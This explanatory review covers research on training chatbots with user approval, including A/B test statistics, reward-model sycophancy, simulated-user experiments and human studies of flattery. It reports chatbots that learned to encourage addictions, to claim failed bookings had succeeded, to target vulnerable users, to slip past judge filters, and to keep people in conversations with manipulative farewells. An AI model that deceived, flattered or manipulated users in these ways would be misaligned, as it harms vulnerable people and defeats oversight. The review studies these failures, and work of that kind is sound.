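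An A/B test normally reports averages. Suppose that 98% of users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the responses they rate, whichever version they have. The other 2% are vulnerable in some way, for example because they are becoming delusional. They approve of 60% of the current model's responses, which sometimes question their beliefs, and 95% of the new variant's, which never do. If everyone rates equally often, the averages are

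$$0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 79.6\%$$

$$0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 95\% = 80.3\%.$$

With 100,000 independent ratings in each arm, this difference is almost four standard errors. The company sees a small but highly statistically significant improvement, all of which comes from the people the new variant is harming.

Vulnerable users may also make up a larger share of ratings than of users. If they rate five times as often as others, they supply about 9% of all ratings, and the average rises by more than three percentage points. Short experiments tend to over-represent very active users anyway, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the views of experts from 15 online platforms.

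Nobody's approval falls in this example, so a search for groups that dislike the new variant would find none. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a related problem in medical trials, where a treatment can harm some patients without worsening any patient's score on a substitute measure, such as a blood test. This can happen even if a better score never hurts anyone, because the treatment also affects health in other ways. Similarly, the damage in the chatbot example comes from the agreement that earned the thumbs-up, not from the thumbs-up itself.

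The company could find the problem by looking at the vulnerable group separately, but its logs don't label people as delusional, so it would have to guess who they are from their conversations. The example also assumes that one variant treats these people differently from everyone else. Simulations in which 2% of users were gullible have shown that a model can learn to do this in training.

### Ratings that come before the consequences

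A user who asks whether to quit a job and open a café can rate the answer within seconds but may not find out for a year whether the advice was good. The rating therefore reflects what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with simulated shoppers. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the shopper could learn the features only by asking. The shopper's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. Training the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation steadily raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that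 two of the three televisions had it, when none did.

Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating. A chatbot trained on these ratings admitted that no television qualified, and satisfaction and utility both rose. A language model played both the shopper and the rater in the main experiments, though a study with human participants also favoured ratings given after the outcome was shown. This remedy suits shopping because researchers can simulate the outcome of a purchase, but it is much harder to simulate how a year of flattery affects someone.

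A test may end too early to measure a change's full effect on retention, because habits and regrets take time to form. Experts told Sigerson and colleagues that a change in social media ranking can take around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, only about 15% of it will have appeared by the end of a one-week test.

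A small early effect may still point in the right direction. Most of the experts thought the short-run and long-run effects of a change rarely have opposite signs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. So the simplest version of the timing argument, that the company need only wait another month or two to see the true result, is probably wrong for most changes.

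This evidence has two limits. First, the exceptions the experts named include changes to signals of content quality, which may be the closest thing on a platform to a change in a chatbot's honesty. Second, the long-run outcomes in these comparisons are ones that matter to the company, such as retention, so even a long test detects harm only if it makes people leave. A user who regrets the chatbot's advice but keeps the subscription counts as a success on both day 7 and day 63.

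### Testing a model with the signal that trained it

Suppose a harmful model has a 10% chance of passing a given check. Two independent checks would let 1% of harmful models through, while using the same check twice would still let through 10%. Training on the check makes this worse, because training reinforces whatever passes.

A chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn from a reward model that predicts what users will like, and an A/B test can still expose errors in those predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could learn to favour long answers because informative answers are often long. Training would then produce longer answers that are no better. Users might find these answers tedious and rate them lower, which would reveal the mistake. But if users also mistake length or praise for quality, their ratings in the test will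 contain the same error as the reward model.

How strongly optimisation amplifies flattery depends on which replies score highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a procedure that generates $N$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $U$ be the share of the model's replies that score no higher than this one. The procedure changes the rate of agreement by

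$$N \cdot \text{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. For example, a model might agree with a false belief in 20% of its replies. If those replies always score highest, keeping the highest-scoring of four replies raises that rate to 59% ($1-0.8^4$). If they always score lowest, the rate falls to 0.16% ($0.2^4$).

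Shapira and colleagues measured which case is more common. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. This is evidence that optimising for human preferences does not always produce flattery, but the share of questions on which agreement scores higher would probably be different for personal advice, where there is no answer key.

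Ratings from live users might favour agreement more than ratings from paid annotators do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are likely to share any misconception in it. Paid annotators often judge replies to someone else's question, whereas the person who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT is nearly always the one who asked.

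### When ratings do track benefit

Statisticians have worked out when a gain on a substitute measure guarantees a gain on the real outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that are sufficient together. For ratings and benefit they amount to the following:

- Within each version, users who give higher ratings also tend to benefit more.
- The new version shifts ratings upwards across the whole scale, so that at every level at least as many users rate above it as before.
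- Among users who give the same rating, those with the new version tend to benefit more than those with the old one.

The A/B test can check the second condition. Flattery violates the third. If the new version gets five stars for an answer that would have got three without the compliments, users who give it five stars are worse off than those who give the old version five stars. The company cannot detect this from ratings alone, because it would need a separate measure of benefit to compare users who gave the same rating.

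The conditions are most plausible where users can check the result before they rate it. A programmer who runs the code can see whether it works, even if the chatbot praises them. The conditions are also more plausible when the two versions have the same tone and differ only in, say, their knowledge of tax law. They are less plausible for medical advice and emotional support, where users often can't judge the answer and may badly want a particular one.

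Flattery may also do less harm than the theory assumes. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a sycophantic chatbot still made the average participant's behaviour less polarised. A reply that favours the user's opinion can still contain arguments the user hadn't considered. If this is typical, each unit of flattery in the ten-candidate example may do little harm, and the version that wins the test will usually be the better one.

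### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

All these arguments assume that something other than users' choices determines what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this openly when they side with system 2. But a person who enjoys an hour of idle conversation has not obviously made a mistake, and people's deliberate judgments can be too strict or merely repeat what others expect. Many adults like a chatbot that encourages them, and many of those who petitioned to keep GPT-4o presumably knew it well. A company that withholds the version users prefer because its staff think users should want something else is substituting its own taste for that of its users.

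This objection is strong when the versions differ only in tone. If two chatbots give the same facts and advice, and users prefer the gushing one, it is hard to say what the company would be protecting them from. The objection is much weaker when the preference rests on a false belief. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work wants an accurate answer. If the chatbot calls a bad plan brilliant, the user gives a thumbs-up because they believe the assessment is honest. A company that corrects the flattery is giving users the assessment they asked for.

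A company that chooses the version with the better metric also overrules some users, because it replaces the old version for everyone who preferred it. Letting each user choose a tone would respect more users' choices than giving everyone the same version, as long as the friendlier settings don't also change the factual content of the answers.

A company can also ask users for their own considered judgment instead of relying on its staff's. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing this with the time they actually spend. In their model the difference is $p/(1-p)$, the part of the session after system 2 wanted to leave. They warn against simply minimising it, because people who never open the app also have no regrets about using it. A survey can reveal only what users know, so it would help a person who stays up too late talking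 to a chatbot, but not one who still believes the business plan is brilliant.

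## Simulations: training a model on user approval

Training a chatbot on user approval could make it more useful, or teach it to flatter and manipulate users. Researchers can study this without putting anyone at risk by having a second language model play the users. In one experiment, the chatbot learned to encourage addictions and to tell simulated users that failed bookings had succeeded. Researchers had earlier studied the simpler question of whether training on human preferences makes models sycophantic at all.

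### Earlier work on human preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed some of the preference data behind Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of those choices. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance that they would choose a response by more than about six percentage points.

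Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made feedback on an argument depend more on whether the user claimed to like it, but made the model less likely to skew a factual answer towards the user's opinion or to repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often. Shapira and colleagues later found similarly mixed results.

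Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no reasons, so this result may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

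Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, repeated the feedback test with two publicly available reward models, UltraRM and Starling-RM. A chatbot commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and they measured how far its comments followed the user's opinion. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments increased sycophancy with UltraRM but reduced it with Starling-RM. Developers had trained Starling-RM only on synthetic preferences, which may have spared it some human bias. Papadatos and Freedman have doubts about this explanation, because the model that produced those preferences was itself sycophantic. They also suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn to reward flattery.

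The Starling result is also less reassuring than it looks, because Starling-LM, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. The test used only 100 poems, but the increase is a reason not to judge a reward model by a single method of optimisation.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then imitates example answers, and finally learns from preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on each model. In these nine comparisons, preference training raised the sycophancy score four times, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it four times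 and left it unchanged once. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

The copies that had only imitated example answers were already about as sycophantic as the finished models. But larger commercial models had written many of those examples, and they had been through preference training themselves, so human approval may have had an indirect influence. An analysis of the models' internal activity also found that the chosen responses in the preference data for all three models leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. The origin of sycophancy remains disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found it in models that had only learned to predict text, while a later test of OpenAI's models did not.

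These results suggest that a company could stop training on user ratings and still have a sycophantic chatbot. They provide less evidence about the effects of starting such training, because the chatbot can then adapt its replies to what it has learned about the user who will rate them.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this situation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and put it through repeated rounds of the same procedure:

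1. The chatbot talks with simulated users. Their opening situations come from a pool of about 128,000, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model takes the user's role and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

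The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs data because it needs only single replies labelled good or bad. Other common methods need pairs of replies to the same prompt. The ratings are also finer than whole numbers. If the rating model gives probability $p(k)$ to the rating $k$, the reply's score is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

A rating model that is evenly split between 7 and 8 therefore gives a score of 7.5.

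The thumbs ratings are relative, since the top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up even if all were acceptable. Each round therefore favours whatever pleased the simulated users slightly more than the rest, and the next round starts from the result. Williams and colleagues continued until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, assuming a developer would choose it too.

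### What the chatbot learned

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and want approval for giving in to it. The chatbot almost always responds responsibly at first, but within a few rounds of training it begins to encourage them. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wants to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan, praises her for being proactive and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

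In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error the user cannot see. Users tend to give poor ratings when the chatbot admits the booking failed. After training, it usually claimed the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

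Users in the advice setting are undecided about doing something risky, such as gambling for the first time or neglecting their medication. The simulation estimates how likely they are to do it after the conversation, then uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Those who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the disadvantages, and many more users went ahead.

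The chatbot's behavior changed least in the political setting, because it already agreed with users often before training. Training made it agree more strongly, even with extreme views. The simulated users were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, and Williams and colleagues expected particularly harmful replies in only one of these groups. For the other groups, the result is closer to ordinary sycophancy.

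Some of this behaviour carried over to new situations. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting also consistently lied about bookings.

### When only 2% of users reward manipulation

It is implausible that everyone who confides in a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, while a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which mentioned traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot for the minority, and traits such as independence for the others.

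Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would change the average by

$$0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 3 = -2.88.$$

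Encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.06. The gain is tiny, but training can keep moving towards it because no other user's rating falls.

The chatbot learned to treat vulnerable users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, the notes recorded that a user liked red if the user was vulnerable and blue otherwise, and the chatbot learned to distinguish the groups even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first. Another variation had no notes, and the opening messages gave few clues. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from a single message but had no trouble after two turns. A company therefore can't rule out this kind of targeting by deleting sensitive labels from the chatbot's memory.

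In the hardest variation, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these variations were vulnerable, which made the behaviour much easier to learn than in the 2% experiment. If only 2% had been vulnerable and the two rates had stayed the same, 93% of the harmful conversations would have been with users who were not vulnerable. Low ratings from those users would presumably have discouraged the behaviour, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on how many users are vulnerable.

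### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In one, a user suggests an answer to a quiz question, and in the other, a user asks for comments on a text after saying whether they like it. They also ran a toxicity test, in which the model completes unfinished sentences.

The test scores often barely changed, even for chatbots that had learned from users who all rewarded harmful behaviour. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of therapy users scored the same as before training. Quiz questions and unfinished sentences contain no sign that the user is vulnerable, so they don't trigger the behaviour. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each launch would help against a model like HH, which flattered people openly, but a test of ordinary questions could miss a model that flattered only some users.

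A judge model given conversations like those in training could detect the blatant manipulation in therapy and politics, but it was less reliable for bookings and advice, where the manipulation was subtler. Outsiders would also struggle to run this check because they don't know what situations the company trained on.

The chatbot's written reasoning didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to explain its motives before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it recommended methamphetamine to a man afraid of losing his job, and one reason it gave was the need "to keep him coming back to therapy". It's unclear how much such statements reveal about why the model behaved as it did. The researchers had pressed it hard in their instructions to name deeper motives, and it may just have produced plausible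 ones.

### Safety training and a judge model

Adding safety examples to each round of training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

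- a general instruction to look for harm
- a written set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the harmful conversations kept as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages did not help.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. A company would find this harder to notice, because a traveller who finds no reservation at the hotel will complain, while one persuaded to stay at home may never learn about the error. The judge model let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the error and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

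In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the blatant cases, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. Training on the borderline conversations that remained was enough to make it more harmful. A filter that judges each conversation separately can therefore fail even if most of its decisions are reasonable.

### How much the simulation resembles real use

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and its error message includes an instruction not to suggest booking again, so the chatbot can offer little real help. In the advice setting, a harmful choice always leads to a good experience. They also chose situations where they expected trouble. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and did not try to estimate how often it happens in actual products.

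Simulated ratings may also differ from those of real people. The same kind of model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both the chatbot and most of the users, and its ratings depended on how the researchers' prompts described those users. Small changes to such prompts can affect results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated users in tests of AI agents, found that the simulated users were more polite than people. When they were told to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of 18 tasks moved into a different category of difficulty.

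The 2% experiment partly addresses this objection, because its result could apply even if only a few people behaved like the simulated users. Evidence from the GPT-4o episode makes it plausible that such people exist. But they would also have to rate responses often enough to influence training, and the chatbot would need some way to recognise them. Few people ever rate a response, and it is unclear how many people in a crisis do.

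Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model, but training on simulated approval also made three versions of Google's Gemma 2 more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. Current chatbots are far more capable than any of these models. They might recognise vulnerable users more easily, but their safety training might also be harder to undo.

Williams and colleagues did not use real people because repeated releases would have been expensive and raised ethical problems. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code. Those evaluators were not users asking for help with their own problems. Developers normally hide annotators' identities from the model, so a model trained on annotators' judgments can learn tricks that work on people in general but not ones aimed at a particular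 person.

The main experiments also used user approval as the only reward. Companies usually combine it with other signals, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train its April 2025 update.

### Training on hearts from real users

Han and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, using three reward models. One was their reward model for hearts, built from the reactions of real Meta AI users. The other two scored helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The researchers trained three variants that differed only in the weight on hearts and compared them in an A/B test.

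| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% lift is statistically fragile, but the 28% lift would remain significant even if the true standard error were more than twice the published one. The variant with the lowest helpfulness score scored highest on hearts in the A/B test. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from another reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Still, the decline in helpfulness scores suggests that the extra hearts did not come from more helpful answers.

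Users often put a heart on a friendly closing message, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training on hearts, the chatbot said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The variant with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, usually when a user's message was unclear. Per million responses, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 21,000 more responses containing "bye".

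In this case, approval and engagement may have favoured opposite behaviour. HH had been too eager to keep the conversation going, whereas Meta's variant ended conversations early. A company that also measured conversation length might have noticed the problem, although the authors found it by reading the responses. They suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where appropriate.

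Apart from the goodbyes, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of responses hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These changes are much milder than those Williams and colleagues found, perhaps because the helpfulness and safety signals limited them, or because real users rarely reward encouragement to do harm. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

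A cheerful tone may itself affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models tuned for warmth had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on the original questions and 11 points higher when the user also stated a belief. Researchers trained those models directly to sound warm, without user ratings, so Meta's variants may not have the same problem. But the heart reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage errors.

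Han and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour by using a sentiment classifier and reading examples, and they acknowledge that this gives an incomplete picture. If the chatbot had learned to treat 2% of users differently, they could easily have missed it.

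## Experiments with people: do users prefer flattery?

Meta's training on hearts changed several of the chatbot's habits at once, so it is hard to tell what users were rewarding. Psychologists and economists have run experiments with chatbots that differ mainly in how far they side with the user. They recruit people online, assign them chatbots at random, and ask what they think of the chatbot and what they mean to do next. People clearly prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that condemns them, and many also prefer it to a neutral one. But in one large experiment, making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering slightly lowered its ratings.

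### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

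In the other two experiments, participants read about a quarrel and imagined that they were the person describing it. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read either an approving reply or one that agreed with the Reddit users.

Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were after approval than after disapproval.

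| | Written quarrels (804 people) | Written quarrels (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The approving replies got better ratings and made people more inclined to return, but less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. All these differences are statistically significant. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.

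People still thought fairly well of the disapproving chatbot after eight rounds of hearing that they had behaved badly. In the live chats, the difference of 0.46 points in quality is an increase of 9%, so the disapproving chatbot must have averaged about 5 out of 7. But a gap of this size would be easy to detect with thousands of users, and a company comparing two versions would see only that one of them scored higher.

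It is less clear how much harm the approval did. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell whether approval made people more self-righteous or disapproval made them doubt themselves. This matters less for the written quarrels, where Reddit users had independently found the writer at fault. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot condemned everyone's behaviour. Some of those people had presumably done nothing wrong, so some of the apologies that approval prevented may not have been owed.

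### A neutral chatbot as the alternative

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second pass removed any remaining validation.

In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and rated the support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths). It also left people 0.39 standard deviations more certain about what to do. On practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily have been chance.

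Another experiment resembled the side-by-side comparisons that companies collect. Each of 500 people described a situation and exchanged three messages with each of three unlabelled chatbots: the sycophantic one, the neutral one and one that challenged their reasoning. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

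People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging chatbot, they were also more likely to call their choice the easiest to talk to and less likely to praise the objectivity of its advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Some people did choose the sycophantic chatbot for its usefulness, but usefulness doesn't explain why it was the most popular choice.

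This preference is not necessarily a mistake, since someone talking about a divorce may want to be understood. It may also be partly a preference for warmth. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but the pass that removed validation from the neutral one may also have removed some ordinary sympathy. A chatbot that says a situation sounds painful and then disagrees with the user's plan might have done better than either.

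The harm also looks milder when the sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect on willingness to apologise came from the disapproving chatbot. It doesn't settle the question, because the two teams asked different things, and people can feel less need to apologise without blaming the other person more.

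### When more flattery lowers ratings

When a company tests a new chatbot, its current one probably already flatters people somewhat, and the new one does so a little more or a little less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closer to this situation than a comparison with a strictly neutral chatbot would. The experiment compared an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one, and no chatbot at all. Each of 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to send a stranger, how to invest, or what tax somebody owes. Most decisions had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat of up to four minutes. The more flattering chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

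The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering chatbot. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings. Among people who decided alone, those who leaned towards a higher number chose numbers about 1.03 standard deviations higher than those who leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

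The more flattering chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the extra flattery removed most of the effect. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering one appears to have reduced them less, although this difference was not always significant. The more flattering chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions.

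Participants also rated each conversation on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The more flattering chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyment. People asked for it again 1.5 percentage points less often, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The underlying model mattered more, since people asked for GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

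In this experiment, the chatbot that seems to have helped users less also received slightly lower ratings. An A/B test large enough to detect such small differences would have favoured the better chatbot. This contradicts the idea that users always give higher ratings to a more flattering chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may already supply about as much validation as people want, so any more puts them off. Checks on 54 other models support part of this explanation. All favoured the user's leaning, and the ordinary chatbot in the experiment was fairly typical. The result may also have arisen because the decisions were mostly impersonal. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want the chatbot to take their side, but someone working out a tax bill wants the right number, especially with a bonus at stake. To separate the two explanations, researchers could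 vary the amount of flattery in conversations about personal problems.

### Keeping people in the conversation

A chatbot can also lengthen conversations by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this on apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

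They then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Companions on five of the apps responded with a manipulative message 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. On the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, they never did. The audit can't show whether the companies intended this. On several apps the companions are characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye even if nobody at the company asked for it.

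De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie. The app then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with one of six messages. Participants could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes, and they didn't know they would receive extra pay for staying.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
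|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative answers significantly increased every measure. People who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say sent almost 16 times as many messages as those who got an ordinary goodbye (up to 14 times, according to the abstract). The comparison makes the tactic look somewhat more effective than it is, because a polite goodbye closes a conversation and an unfinished remark invites a question. The messages were also short, at about five words each.

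The extra use doesn't appear to come from enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues found that participants' reported curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the unfinished remark, and their reported anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics. They also read 250 conversations in which the person had written back. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One offered to come back after eight in the evening. Another asked Jessie whether it was threatening them, which would count as engagement in a tally of messages sent.

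Such tactics can drive users away later. In a final experiment, people shown manipulative goodbyes felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it. They also thought the company faced a greater legal risk. Needy and coercive messages caused the strongest backlash. The HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary of the research adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intention.

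A company that tracked both conversation length and retention might therefore notice the problem, but only if the people who intended to leave did so before the test ended. The unfinished remark would be the hardest tactic to detect, because it lengthened conversations the most but drew negative reactions from only 4% of the people who wrote back to it, compared with 33% for the grabbed arm. A company that tried all five tactics and dropped the ones that made people angry would probably keep the unfinished remark.

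### Who notices flattery, and who minds

People often mistake flattery for an impartial opinion. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the live chats, people who talked with the approving chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked with the disapproving one. In one of the experiments with written quarrels, approval changed people's judgments more if they considered the adviser objective.

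Half of the participants in that experiment were also told that a person had written the reply, and the other half that an AI had. People rated the supposed human adviser higher, by 0.64 points for quality, but approval influenced their judgments about equally in both groups. A warning that an answer comes from a machine may therefore make people more sceptical of the machine but not of its praise.

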